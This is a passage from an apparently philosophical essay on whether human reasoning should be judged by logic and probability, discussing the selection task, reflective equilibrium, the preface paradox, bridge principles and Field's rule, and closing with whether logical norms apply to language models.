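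4. So both theories will contain the same principles, and people's underlying ability can't fall short of how they ought to reason.

Cohen accepted that people make mistakes. He borrowed the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between *competence*, the grammar rules a speaker has internalised, and *performance*, what the speaker actually says. A tired speaker may produce an ungrammatical sentence without having the wrong grammar. Cohen thought that people may likewise draw a bad inference because their attention lapses or the problem creates an illusion. In other cases he blamed a lack of mathematical education, or experimenters who had chosen the wrong standard or misapplied the right one.

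Cohen's first two steps use reflective equilibrium, Goodman's method of adjusting judgments and rules to fit each other. Suppose someone accepts this argument: "If it has rained, the street is wet. The street is wet. So it has rained." They might state the rule behind it as "if A then B; B; so A". Then they realise that a street-cleaning lorry would make the street wet on a dry day, so they give up both the rule and their judgment that the argument was valid. They reach equilibrium when their rules and judgments agree and they see no reason to change either. John Rawls applied the method to ethics.

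However, someone could reach equilibrium and still endorse a fallacy. For example, many well-educated people find it hard to believe in *regression to the mean*, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The pupil with the best mark in one test will probably do a little worse in the next, because some of the first mark was luck. Someone might expect the top pupil to do just as well again, adopt that as a general rule, and never notice a conflict. If equilibrium makes a rule right, this mistaken rule is right for that person.

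Stich pressed this objection by arguing that different people may well have different competences, as speakers of French and Korean do. Cohen would then have to say which competence is correct. He could say that everyone's own competence is right for them, or that the majority's is right for everyone, but either answer could make an obviously bad way of reasoning count as good. Cohen had suggested that the ability to reason may be innate, and so presumably shared. Stich replied that this was a question for research and that Cohen had given no evidence for his suggestion.

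Cohen could attribute mistakes about regression to a lack of education. But that education has to come from people who already know better, and their knowledge may not rest on untutored intuitions. The students who kept defending their choice of circle card are a harder case for both sides, because they seem to have reflected without correcting their mistake. A defender of equilibrium can answer that the students hadn't finished reflecting, since they admitted that a card they had not asked to see made the claim false.

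In 1985 Stich still thought a version of the method could work if the equilibrium used was that of experts. On this view, when psychologists mark an answer about regression wrong, they are comparing it with principles that statisticians accept on reflection. This describes the psychologists' practice well, but it's less clear that it justifies it. We trust statisticians about the top pupil because their predictions come true and they can explain why, and those would be good reasons even if statisticians had never reflected on their intuitions.

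### What question were people answering?

In the 1990s the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater offered a different defence of the people who turn over E and 5. They treated the selection task as a problem of gathering evidence. On their account, people want to know whether a claim holds in general, and they pick the cards they expect to reduce their uncertainty most.

In a made-up example, 10 of the 100 guests at a party ate the mussels, and 20 of the 100 fell ill. You consider two hypotheses equally likely: everyone who ate the mussels fell ill, or the illness had nothing to do with the mussels. Under the first, all 10 guests who ate the mussels are ill, along with 10 others. Under the second, a fifth of each group is ill, which makes 2 of the 10 who ate the mussels and 18 of the other 90. You may ask one guest one question.

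| Guest | Question | Chance of "yes" if the claim is true | Chance of "yes" if there is no connection | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ate mussels (like E) | Are you ill? | 100% | 20% | 0.61 bits |
| Is ill (like 5) | Did you eat mussels? | 50% | 10% | 0.15 bits |
| Is well (like 4) | Did you eat mussels? | 0% | 10% | 0.05 bits |
| Ate no mussels (like C) | Are you ill? | 11% | 20% | 0.01 bits |

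A *bit* is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, which is also how uncertain you are about the mussels to begin with. The last column gives the average amount by which an answer reduces this uncertainty. To calculate it, write H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) for the uncertainty of a yes-or-no question whose answer is "yes" with probability p. The ill guest will say "yes" with probability 0.3, the average of 50% and 10%, so the expected information is

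H(0.3) − ½[H(0.5) + H(0.1)] ≈ 0.88 − 0.73 = 0.15.

Only the guest who ate mussels and the guest who is well could refute the claim. But 95 times out of 100 the well guest will say "no", which raises your confidence in it only from 50% to about 53%. The ill guest can't refute the claim, but a "yes" would raise your confidence to about 83%. If you could question two guests, the best choices would be the one who ate mussels and the one who is ill. These correspond to E and 5, a common wrong answer.

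This ranking depends on mussel-eating and illness both being fairly rare. If 80 of the 100 guests had eaten mussels and 90 had fallen ill, the well guest would be worth 0.61 bits and the ill guest 0.01. Oaksford and Chater argued that people usually make "if" claims about rare things, so a habit of checking the E and 5 cases would be useful in daily life.

This is less convincing as a defence of the answer itself. In the circle version, the experimenters asked whether the claim was true "for these cards", and what is behind the 5 can't affect that. Odd numbers aren't rare either. Oaksford and Chater explain well why sensible people choose the 5, but those people still seem to have answered a question about the world in general when the experimenters asked about four cards.

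Ordinary conversation can cause a similar mismatch. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that listeners expect speakers to be relevant and to give enough information. If a host says that some of the guests are ill, we assume that not all of them are, because otherwise the host would have said "all". In logic, "some guests are ill" is true even if every guest is. So a participant who learns that all the guests are ill may deny that some are. This answer is a logical error, but it is reasonable given what "some" usually conveys. Politzer (2004), in *Rationality and the experimental study of reasoning*, surveyed three decades of such experiments and raised problems of communication between experimenters and participants.

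The everyday reading of "some" can't by itself explain the content effect that Evans and colleagues found. Their valid arguments had the same form, including the word "some", whether or not the conclusion was believable, yet acceptance fell from 92% for believable conclusions to 46% for unbelievable ones.

Critics also gave a conversational explanation for another famous result. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination as a student. Of the participants with no background in statistics, 89% thought it more probable that she was a feminist bank teller than that she was a bank teller. These rankings are incoherent in the same way as the ones about the computer scientist who climbs. Jonathan Adler replied that people expect the description of Linda to matter, and that it matters only if they take "bank teller" to mean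 a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Samuels and colleagues point out that Tversky and Kahneman had controlled for that reading and still found the effect.

Samuels and colleagues noticed that worries about misunderstanding also apply to correct answers. Someone may misread a question, reason badly about it, and still happen to give the answer the experimenter wanted.

### Ability as evidence for a standard

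In work they brought together in 2000, the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West tried to tell participants' mistakes from experimenters' mistakes by comparing people's answers on reasoning problems with their scores on tests of general ability. They argued that abler people should meet the experimenters' standard more often if it was the right one. If abler people preferred the other answer, perhaps the experimenters had chosen the wrong standard or misunderstood how people read the problem.

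More able participants were more likely to give the textbook answer on many problems, including the selection task with letters and numbers and syllogisms with misleading content. On a few other problems they were no more likely to do so, and Stanovich and West took this as a reason to doubt the textbook answer to those problems.

Their results are awkward for Oaksford and Chater, because it would be odd for abler people to avoid the 5 if choosing it were simply the better answer. But the results don't settle the matter, because schools teach some of the skills that ability tests measure, and high scorers may just have learned to read questions as examiners do. Clever people can also share a mistake. Ability is useful evidence of which answers take more effort or training, but we need another reason to think those answers are right.

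In *From Is to Ought*, Elqayam and Over (2016) describe the two camps that formed around this question. *Meliorists*, such as Stanovich and West, think people often fall short of good standards and can improve with education. *Panglossians*, such as Oaksford and Chater, think people are rational by default, and that when people's reasoning doesn't match a standard, psychologists should usually blame the standard.

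### Elqayam and Evans against inferring "ought" from "is"

Jonathan Evans, who had measured the content effect in 1983, came to think that both camps were making the same mistake. Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting "ought" from "is"*, argued against *normativism*, the idea that human thinking reflects a formal system such as logic or probability theory and that psychologists should judge it by that system. They objected mainly to the second claim.

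Suppose an experiment shows that Oaksford and Chater's theory predicts people's card choices better than logic does. Concluding from this that people *ought* to choose cards as the theory predicts means inferring an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider a fallacy. Elqayam and Evans found such inferences on both sides of the debate. Oaksford and Chater used the most common answers as a guide to the right standard, and Stanovich, in his earlier work, used the answers of the most able participants.

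Elqayam and Evans rejected the idea that people ought to follow a formal system whatever their goals, but they did not object to every use of "ought". They distinguished "poverty should not exist", which expresses a judgment, from "you must take the second exit", which gives a driver directions to a destination. Advice of the second kind depends on a goal. If you want to find out what made the guests ill, for example, you ought to question someone who ate the mussels.

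Elqayam and Evans recommended that psychologists follow the example of linguists, who describe the grammar that speakers have internalised without asking whether French is more correct than Korean. Psychologists could then measure rationality, if they wanted to, by how well people achieve their own goals. Elqayam and Evans also thought that the concern with correct answers had distorted research, for example by leading psychologists to treat correct answers as a sign of careful analytic thought. The 1983 results show that this is risky. Students accepted 92% of the valid arguments with believable conclusions, but they accepted the invalid ones with believable conclusions just as often, so their correct answers are not evidence that they had followed the logic.

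Oaksford and Chater replied that they were trying to explain how people reason, so they had not derived an "ought". That is accurate when a psychologist uses the mussels calculation to predict choices, but not when the claim is that people who turn over the 5 are being rational, which requires a standard of rationality as well as a prediction.

Buckwalter and Stich (2011) raised reflective equilibrium as a challenge to Elqayam and Evans. The method starts from judgments people actually make and ends with rules they ought to follow. If the method is legitimate, evidence about human judgments bears on how people ought to reason. But Elqayam and Evans could ask why people should follow rules that survive reflection, and any answer would need an "ought" that didn't come from an experiment.

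Schurz (2011) agreed that "ought" doesn't follow from "is" but thought psychologists could keep their standards. He held that norms of reasoning are justified mainly by leading people to the truth. This seems to be the best of the replies. Valid arguments never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and this can be established without studying how people reason. Anyone who wants true beliefs therefore has a reason to care whether an argument is valid. That reason depends on a goal, as Elqayam and Evans would insist, but most people have that goal when they ask what follows from something.

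Other critics doubted that psychologists could drop standards altogether. One commentary, *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), argued that reasoning is a competence and that competence is a normative concept. A linguist describing French grammar has to separate speakers' slips from the rules, and a psychologist describing reasoning has to do something similar. Fuller and Samuels (2011) agreed with much of the attack on normativism but didn't expect abandoning it to bring the benefits Elqayam and Evans wanted.

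The debate continued in a collection of articles that Elqayam and Over introduced in 2016. Jonathan Baron argued there that psychologists who want to improve people's decisions need a standard for what counts as an improvement. Vincenzo Crupi and Vittorio Girotto thought that many apparent disputes about standards were really about which standard applied to a problem, or how to match people's answers to it. Their view fits the selection task rather well, since Wason and Oaksford could agree on what would make the claim false of the four cards and on which guest to question first, but still disagree about what the participants were trying to do.

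Evans conceded in the same collection that psychologists can and should describe departures from a standard as errors. He denied only that these errors show people to be irrational, since he attributed them to limited mental capacity. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had also stressed such limits when he asked whether logic provides rules for what to believe.

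## Whether logic tells anyone how to think, 1984–2021

Psychologists who mark invalid answers as mistakes assume that people ought to reason logically. In *Logic and Reasoning*, Harman (1984) asked whether logic contains any such instruction and had great trouble finding one.

Harman thought people tend to confuse reasoning with proof. A proof shows that some claims imply another claim. Reasoning, as he uses the word, is changing one's beliefs, including giving up old ones as well as adding new ones. Every argument of the form "p; if p then q; so q", which logicians call *modus ponens*, is valid. But this is a fact about claims, not about anyone's beliefs.

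Suppose you believe that the library is open this morning, and that if it is open, its lights are on. Then you walk past and see that the windows are dark. Your two beliefs imply that the lights are on, but you should give up one of them rather than accept that conclusion. Logic shows that your beliefs don't fit with what you saw, but it doesn't settle whether the library is closed or open with its lights off.

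Harman considered the view that logic is a science like physics or chemistry, but more abstract. A common objection comes from a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to accept the conclusion. Achilles persuades it to accept another premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion is true too. The tortoise still refuses the conclusion, however many premises Achilles adds in this way. Harman agreed that a reasoner needs a readiness to draw conclusions as well as premises. But this applies to every kind of inference, including guesses about the weather, so it gives logic no special role. He found no good objection to the view, yet he still felt, "perhaps irrationally", that logic must have something special to do with reasoning.

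### Four objections to two simple rules

Two rules seem to express what logic demands of us:

- The implication rule: if your beliefs imply a claim, you ought to believe that claim.
- The consistency rule: you ought to avoid having inconsistent beliefs.

The rules are connected, because anyone who follows the implication rule and never believes both a claim and its negation will have consistent beliefs. Suppose someone believes that Ann is at the museum or the concert, that she isn't at the museum, and that she isn't at the concert. The first two beliefs imply that she is at the concert, so by the implication rule this person ought to believe that she is, which directly contradicts the third belief.

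*Consequence and normative guidance* (Steinberger 2017) sets out four objections to the implication rule, most of which come from Harman. Two also raise problems for the consistency rule.

The objection from *belief revision*, illustrated by the library example, is that we should sometimes drop a premise instead of accepting what it implies. The philosopher John Broome added that every claim implies itself, so by the implication rule you ought to believe whatever you already believe. Someone who has decided for no reason that their neighbour is a spy would then be obliged to keep believing it.

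The objection from *clutter* is that most of what our beliefs imply is useless. In Steinberger's example, "Vienna is the capital of Austria" implies "Vienna is the capital of Austria or Stalin was a lizard". It also implies infinitely many other claims of this kind, and nobody ought to fill their memory with them. Harman was talking about explicit beliefs here. In a sense you already believed that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, but you didn't need to store it anywhere. (Rewarding a language model for every valid step would invite the same kind of clutter, unless the reward also penalised useless steps.)

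The implication rule also makes *excessive demands*. The standard axioms of arithmetic imply some theorems whose shortest proofs have more steps than there are protons in the visible universe. If people are obliged to do only what they can, nobody who believes the axioms is obliged to believe those theorems. Inconsistencies can also be hard to find. Frege's 1893 book contained one that he learned of only when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902.

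Even when we find an inconsistency, we may not know how to remove it. For example, the sentence "This sentence is false" is false if it is true, and true if it is false. So something most of us believe about truth must be wrong, but few of us could say what. Harman thought that ordinary people should usually live with such paradoxes and try to keep them from affecting their other beliefs.

The remaining objection is the *preface paradox*, which David Makinson described in 1965. Steinberger imagines a woman who has written a carefully researched book about aardvarks. She has good reason to believe each claim in it, but she also knows that people make mistakes, so she believes at least one of the claims is false. Her beliefs are inconsistent, but it would be unreasonable to give any of them up. If the book contains 300 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, and the errors are unrelated,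 the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Yet under the implication rule she ought to believe that the whole book is true, because that follows from the claims taken together.

### Bridge principles

These objections defeat the implication rule as it stands, but a more careful rule might survive them. The philosopher John MacFarlane, in a talk in 2004, gave the name *bridge principle* to any rule linking a fact about what follows logically to what a reasoner ought to believe. He then listed the options systematically. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, his rules differ in three respects:

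- Strength: a rule can use "ought", "may" or "has a reason to". Other considerations can outweigh a reason, but "ought" is strict.
- Polarity: a positive rule is about believing the conclusion, and a negative rule is about not disbelieving it. To disbelieve a claim is to reject it as false, so someone with no opinion neither believes nor disbelieves it.
- Scope: the word "ought" (or "may", or "has a reason to") can apply to the conclusion only, to the whole combination of beliefs, or to the premises and the conclusion separately.

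This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 rules. Scope is the hardest of the three factors to grasp, so here are three positive "ought" rules that differ only in scope, applied to the dark library. The premises are that the library is open and that if it is open, its lights are on.

| Scope | Rule for a valid argument | What you ought to do on seeing the dark windows |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | If you believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. | Believe that the lights are on. |
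| Wide | You ought not to believe the premises without believing the conclusion. | Believe that the lights are on, or give up a premise. |
| Both-sided | If you ought to believe the premises, you ought to believe the conclusion. | The rule makes no demand, because you no longer ought to believe both premises. |

The narrow rule is the same as the implication rule. The wide rule lets you revise your beliefs, and it also handles Broome's twist, since nobody can believe that their neighbour is a spy and also fail to believe it. But you could satisfy the wide rule by ignoring the windows and insisting that the lights are on. The both-sided rule prevents this, but it helps only once you know which premises you ought to believe.

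None of these three rules solves the preface paradox. The wide rule requires the author to believe that the whole book is true or to give up one of her claims. If she ought to believe each claim, the both-sided rule requires her to believe that the whole book is true.

Negative rules avoid clutter, because someone who has never thought about Stalin and lizards hasn't rejected anything. But they may be too lenient. Someone who believes that it is raining and that the kettle is on, but has no opinion about whether both are true, breaks no negative rule. Another way to avoid clutter is to keep the positive rule but apply it only to conclusions you have some reason to consider.

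To deal with excessive demands, we can add the condition "if you know that the conclusion follows" to each of the eighteen rules. You then don't have to believe theorems that nobody could prove. MacFarlane objected that this rewards ignorance, because the less logic you know, the more freely you can believe what you like. For example, someone could believe both premises of Evans and colleagues' valid argument about cheap cigarettes without seeing that they imply that some cigarettes aren't addictive. That person could reject the conclusion without breaking any rule.

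Replacing "know" with "believe" in the rule has the stranger result that anyone who sincerely accepts the fallacy about rain and the wet street must reason by it. Some philosophers accept that result, since a person who ignores their own principles seems even less rational than one who follows bad ones.

The preface paradox might go away if we replaced "ought" with "has a reason to". The author would have a reason to believe that her whole book is true, but a stronger reason to be modest. But "has a reason to" seems too weak in ordinary cases. If you believe that Ann is either in the museum or at the concert, and that she isn't in the museum, but deny that she is at the concert, you have made a mistake, and we wouldn't ask whether you had a good reason to deny it.

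MacFarlane concluded that no rule could meet all these requirements. He was willing to keep a strict "ought" and accept that the author's obligations really conflict, so she falls short whatever she believes. This view is possible, but it is not much use to the author.

Other philosophers replace consistency with a weaker requirement. Branden Fitelson and Kenny Easwaran proposed a test based on accuracy. Roughly, a set of beliefs fails if some alternative set would be at least as accurate however things turned out, and more accurate in at least one case. The aardvark author seems to pass. Changing her mind and denying that the book contained a mistake would leave her with one fewer false belief if the book were perfect, but one more if it weren't.

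### Adding up doubts

The author's problem partly comes from treating belief as all or nothing. Degrees of belief can express that she is nearly certain of each claim but not of all of them together. In *The Normative Role of Logic* (Field and Milne, 2009), Hartry Field defended a connection between logic and rationality against Harman, using a rule about how confident we should be in the conclusion of a valid argument.

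Write b(A) for your degree of belief in A, and call 1 − b(A) your doubt about A. The rule follows from probability theory in a few steps:

1. In a valid argument, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false.
2. So the conclusion can't be more likely to be false than it is that some premise is false.
3. The probability that some premise is false is at most the sum of the doubts about the premises. (It may be less, because the sum counts a case twice if two premises are false in it.)
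4. So your doubt about the conclusion should be no greater than the sum of your doubts about the premises.

With n premises, this means

1 − b(C) ≤ [1 − b(A₁)] + … + [1 − b(Aₙ)],

which we can rearrange to give Field's rule:

b(C) ≥ b(A₁) + … + b(Aₙ) − (n − 1).

If you believe each of 20 premises to degree 0.99, you should believe the conclusion to degree at least 19.8 − 19 = 0.80. With 100 such premises, the minimum is 99 − 99 = 0, so the argument guarantees nothing. The table also shows the probability that all the premises are true if their errors are unrelated.

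| Premises, each believed to 0.99 | Minimum belief in the conclusion | Chance that all premises are true, if errors are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

The minimum of 0 can actually occur. In a raffle with 100 tickets and exactly one winner, you should be 99% sure that ticket 1 will lose, 99% sure that ticket 2 will lose, and so on. Together, these 100 claims imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false.

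Field's rule fits the preface paradox well. With 300 claims each believed to degree 0.99, the sum is 297 − 299 = −2, so the rule places no limit on how strongly the author may doubt that her whole book is true. Like the wide rule, it also lets you respond to an unwelcome conclusion by becoming less sure of the premises.

A thousand valid steps from certain premises lead to a certain conclusion, so length alone doesn't weaken an argument. But long arguments outside mathematics usually add new premises along the way, and the doubts about those premises add up. Doubts about the steps also add up, because an argument with true premises can reach a false conclusion only if one of its steps is invalid. If you are 99% sure that each of 100 steps is valid, your doubts can total 100%, so the argument guarantees no minimum probability for its conclusion even when its premises are certain. The conclusion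 may still be true, and other evidence may support it.

Logic alone doesn't seem to determine how confident anyone should be. Some philosophers would also say that only probability theory contributes anything here. I think that goes a little too far, because the derivation starts from the fact that a valid argument can't have true premises and a false conclusion.

Harman's more practical objection to reasoning by probabilities was that the calculations soon become unmanageable. Twenty yes-or-no claims can be true or false in 2²⁰ combinations, which is over a million, and a complete set of probabilities has to cover them all. Field's rule is much less demanding because it only requires adding up the doubts about the premises. Still, hardly anyone knows whether they believe something to degree 0.98 or 0.99.

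### Advice, assessment and blame

Whether that matters depends on what the rule is for. In *Three ways in which logic might be normative*, Steinberger (2019) argued that Harman and his critics had been answering different questions. In one of his examples, someone lends a bicycle to a friend whose car has broken down, and the friend dies in an accident on the way to work. If results determine whether an act is right or wrong, lending the bicycle was wrong. But the lender couldn't have foreseen the accident and shouldn't be blamed for it, and "do whatever turns out best" would have been useless advice.

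Steinberger distinguishes three jobs that a rule can do:

- *Directives* guide someone who is deciding what to do or believe.
- *Evaluations* set a standard for judging acts or beliefs from outside, whether or not anyone could have met it.
- *Appraisals* are the basis for praising or blaming people.

The card experiments illustrate the difference. Participants who concluded that the hand held a ten gave an invalid answer, and saying so is an evaluation. Whether they deserve blame is less clear, since most people make this mistake, though a logic teacher might expect better from a student at the end of a course. A useful directive would be to look for a hand that fits the premises and has no ten. Evans later held that such answers are errors but don't show people to be irrational, which makes good sense if we separate evaluation from blame.

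Harman wanted directives, because he thought a theory of reasoning should give people advice they can follow. Clutter and excessive demands are serious objections to a directive, but they don't count against an evaluation, which can describe an ideal that nobody reaches. MacFarlane's complaint about rewarding ignorance counts against an evaluation but not a directive, because advice has to depend on what the reasoner can tell about an argument, while the argument's validity does not.

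In his later work, Field treated his rule as a way to evaluate beliefs. So he could be right that logic sets a standard for our beliefs even if Harman is right that it gives us no advice. Steinberger found MacFarlane's view harder to classify, because some of its requirements suit blame and others suit evaluation.

The preface paradox also looks different once we separate these jobs. At least one of the author's beliefs is false, so her beliefs fall short of the ideal if we judge them only by truth. But she still needs advice about what to believe, and Steinberger suggests roughly this rule: if, as far as you can tell, a conclusion follows from what you believe, you have a reason not to believe the premises while rejecting the conclusion. This reason should be as binding as an "ought" when only a handful of beliefs are involved, but modesty can outweigh it when there are enough to fill a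 book.

Evershed (2021), in *Another way logic might be normative*, objected that the number of beliefs can't make the difference. Suppose you believe that 1 is less than 2, 2 is less than 3, and so on up to 10,000. Then you learn that if one number is less than a second, and the second is less than a third, the first is less than the third. You now have about ten thousand premises, and you plainly ought to conclude that 1 is less than 10,000.

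Evershed's other example is an argument with only two premises. The first is that you know you are reading only if you know you aren't a brain in a vat, having false experiences. The second is that you don't know you aren't a brain in a vat. It follows that you don't know you are reading. Many people find both premises convincing and still reject the conclusion. Evershed thinks they have good grounds for accepting the premises and for rejecting the conclusion, just as the author has good grounds for her inconsistent beliefs.

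Field's rule can handle the numbers. You have no doubt about any of the premises, so the doubts add up to zero however many premises there are. In the brain in a vat case, if you are 99% sure that you know you are reading, your doubts about the two premises have to add up to at least 0.99, so your confidence in at least one of them can't be much above 50%. This seems reasonable to me, though someone who finds both premises obvious will probably take it as an objection to the rule. Either way, the total amount of doubt looks like a better guide than the number of premises.

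### Rules about invalid arguments

Evershed's own answer to Harman is a directive about invalid arguments. Roughly, if your best estimate is that some premises don't imply a conclusion, you ought not to come to believe that conclusion by deducing it from them.

In one of his examples, someone infers that Hypatia is a woman from the premises that she is mortal and that if she is a woman, she is mortal. The conclusion is true and well supported by other evidence, but nobody should reach it this way. The rule governs how people form a belief, so they may hold the same belief on other grounds. They may also expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before, provided they don't treat this as a deduction. The host in the party example may expect Bill to come on the same condition.

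The rule avoids most of Harman's objections because it never requires anyone to believe anything. Following it can't fill your memory with useless claims, make you accept an absurd conclusion, or force the aardvark author to give up a belief. Because it includes the phrase "in your best estimation", it doesn't require more logical skill than you have. Evershed also gives an evaluation, which drops that phrase, and an appraisal, which applies when you ought to recognise that the argument is invalid.

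People usually commit a fallacy because they think the argument is valid, so the rule is weak as advice. The participants who wrote that the hand held a ten presumably thought their argument was valid, and the directive would not have stopped them. Under the evaluation, their deduction is still incorrect, but Harman was asking for more than that. Evershed's prohibition is sensible, but he leaves open what we should do with conclusions that do follow from their premises.

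### Where the "ought" comes from

Even a perfect bridge principle might not show that the "ought" comes from logic. Gillian Russell argued in her 2020 article "Logic Isn't Normative" that it doesn't. As Evershed explains her position, logic would be normative only if logical facts by themselves, without any norm outside logic, required people to reason in certain ways. By analogy, if the last train leaves at 23:10, you ought to leave the pub by 23:00, but only because you ought to get home. The validity of an argument matters to what you should believe because you ought to believe what is true. Frege derived rules for thinking from laws of truth in the same way.

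Russell accepts that there could be correct bridge principles even if she is right. So her view doesn't make it acceptable to believe the premises about Ann and deny that Ann is at the concert. Russell denies only that logic alone makes this a mistake.

If the demand comes from the aim of believing truths, other sciences should produce similar demands. As Harman also noticed, we shouldn't keep believing things we know can't all be true, whether the obstacle is logical, chemical or geological. He thought logic might still be special in one way. "A solid iron ball is floating on the pond" is consistent by itself but inconsistent with the belief that solid iron sinks in water. Perhaps whenever we know that some beliefs can't all be true, they are logically inconsistent with something else we believe. Logic would then be involved in every such case, but only because it is so general.

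Niko Kolodny goes further and denies that there is any requirement to be coherent for its own sake. If you believe both that the library's lights are on and that they are off, your evidence fails to support at least one of these beliefs. Kolodny thinks your only mistake is believing something without enough evidence. You could satisfy a rule against contradictory beliefs by ignoring the dark windows and believing only that the lights are on. He considers it a fetish to care about that kind of coherence.

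This explains well what was wrong with the wide rule, which allowed the same response to the dark library. It also fits the preface paradox, because the author has good evidence for each of her beliefs.

Broome replied that Kolodny assumes the evidence never leaves us free to believe either of two contradictory claims. Suppose it sometimes does, so that a detective may reasonably believe either that the butler did it or that he didn't. Believing both would still be a mistake, and the evidence for each belief taken separately wouldn't explain why. Kolodny can answer that when the evidence is balanced, the detective should believe neither. This seems right about the butler, but whether it is always right depends on how strictly belief has to follow the evidence.

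Alex Worsnip raised a different problem, which involves misleading evidence about one's own judgment. A doctor might correctly work out from a chart that a patient needs 20 milligrams of a drug, and then a colleague might tell her, wrongly but convincingly, that she is too tired to read charts properly. The chart still supports that dose, while the colleague's warning supports the belief that she has misread the chart. If she follows each piece of evidence separately, she may end up believing "the dose is 20 milligrams, but my evidence doesn't support that". Something has gone wrong, even though each half of that belief seems to fit some of her evidence.

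Logic would also keep a role if Kolodny were right that there is no separate duty to be coherent. When one claim implies another, no evidence can make the first more likely than the second, so anyone who follows the evidence has to respect such implications.

### When logicians disagree

All these rules apply to valid arguments, and logicians don't fully agree on which arguments are valid. But Field argues that their disputes are about something real. On his view, accepting an argument as valid partly means accepting that people ought not to believe its premises without believing its conclusion. Two logicians who disagree about whether an argument is valid therefore also disagree about whether someone who believes only the premises has made a mistake.

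The inference from "it is not the case that not-A" to "A" is valid in classical logic, where every claim or its denial is true, so ruling out the denial leaves only the claim. It isn't valid in *intuitionistic* logic, which grew out of the view that a mathematical claim is true only if we can prove it. On that view, showing that a claim can't be refuted doesn't prove it.

Here is a case where this matters. Let P be a mathematical claim that nobody has proved or refuted.

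1. Suppose that "P or not-P" is false.
2. Then P is false, and not-P is false too.
3. But if P is false, not-P is true, which is a contradiction.
4. So it is not the case that "P or not-P" is false.
5. Therefore, P or not-P.

Both logicians accept the argument up to line 4, but only the classical logician accepts line 5. The intuitionist holds that proving an "or" claim requires proving one of its halves, and nobody has done that. Under the wide rule, the classical logician should say that the intuitionist has failed to believe something they ought to. The intuitionist can reply that the classical logician has drawn an invalid conclusion, which Evershed's rule forbids.

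J. C. Beall and Greg Restall think that both logics can be correct. An argument is valid if its conclusion is true in every case where its premises are true, and they argue that "case" can be defined in more than one good way. If they are right, neither logician is making a mistake, and each only has to follow the rules of their chosen logic.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty for this solution. Suppose neither logic ever leads from truth to falsehood, but one accepts more arguments than the other. Then anyone who wants true beliefs has a reason to prefer the logic that accepts more, since it leads to more of them. This would favour classical logic, which accepts every argument that intuitionistic logic accepts and more. But an intuitionist who thinks classical logic is wrong won't grant that its extra arguments preserve truth.

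Steinberger's distinction helps in judging people who adopt the wrong logic. Suppose someone adopts intuitionistic logic because of an argument that seems excellent but contains a subtle error. If classical logic is correct, their refusal to accept line 5 falls short of the ideal. They may still be following the best advice available to them, and it would be harsh to blame them.

Few everyday verdicts depend on this dispute. The two logics agree about Ann and about Mary's ace, so an examiner can mark those answers without choosing between them. To mark a mathematical proof that depends on line 5, the examiner has to choose a logic and should say which one.

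## Whether logical norms apply to a language model

An examiner who has chosen a logic can mark a language model's proof the same way as a student's. When a student's proof contains an invalid step, we also say that the student reasoned badly. It is less clear that we should say this of the model. Something that doesn't reason can go wrong without reasoning badly, as a toaster does when it burns the bread.

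In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational from being arational. Someone with contradictory beliefs is *irrational* because they fall short of standards that apply to them, while a toaster is *arational* because those standards don't apply to it. A model that wrongly answers that Mary must have an ace could be either, and we couldn't tell which from its answer.

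### Beliefs that aim at truth

Most of the rules that philosophers have proposed for logical reasoning are about beliefs, so they apply to a language model only if it has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues assume that a model's internal states can represent the world, and ask whether any of these states are beliefs. A belief is a state that is defective if it is false. For example, someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant makes a mistake by believing that they are, but not by imagining it.

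A base model's internal states don't seem to meet this test, since they function to help predict text, and much of that text contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues argue that the states can acquire truth as their aim if developers reward truthful answers in post-training. The model then ought to avoid contradictory beliefs, because they can't all be true.

They also mention the difficulty that people who rate a model's answers reward what they think is true, and they are sometimes wrong. This doesn't seem to rule out the model having beliefs, because teachers also reward pupils for saying what the teachers believe, and pupils still have beliefs.

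For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues propose asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the probabilities it gives to ways of saying yes and ways of saying no:

degree of belief in p = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

Suppose a model is asked whether Ann is at the concert, and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, with the rest going to evasive answers. Dividing the probability of "yes" by the total for "yes" and "no" gives a degree of belief of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. If the same method gives 0.5 for the claim that Ann is *not* at the concert, the two numbers add up to more than 1, and the model is incoherent. But as Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street have objected, the probability of a word is not obviously a degree of belief in a claim. A model might favour "yes" only because quiz questions in its training text usually had that answer.

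### Logic and the rules of chess

Some philosophers think that logic applies to anything that thinks, whatever its beliefs are for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains their view by comparing traffic rules with the rules of chess. Someone who ignores the speed limit is still driving, but someone who keeps moving rooks diagonally, and doesn't care when the opponent objects, is no longer playing chess. The rules of chess are *constitutive*, meaning they make the activity what it is. The constitutive view of logic, which scholars have attributed to Kant and Frege among others, holds that thinking depends on the laws of logic in a similar way.

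This can't mean that thinkers always obey those laws, because people who get the card problem wrong are still thinking. A chess player who makes an illegal move by accident is still playing chess if they are prepared to take it back. William Taschek, interpreting Frege, proposed a similar condition for thinkers. They must be able to recognise logical mistakes in their own and other people's reasoning, at least when they are sincere and reflective, and perhaps with some prompting. They needn't be able to state the rule they broke.

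A model would therefore have to treat logic as a standard for its answers, not just get most of them right. If it answers that the hand must hold a ten, and a user describes a hand that fits both premises but has no ten, the model should recognize that its answer was wrong.

### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

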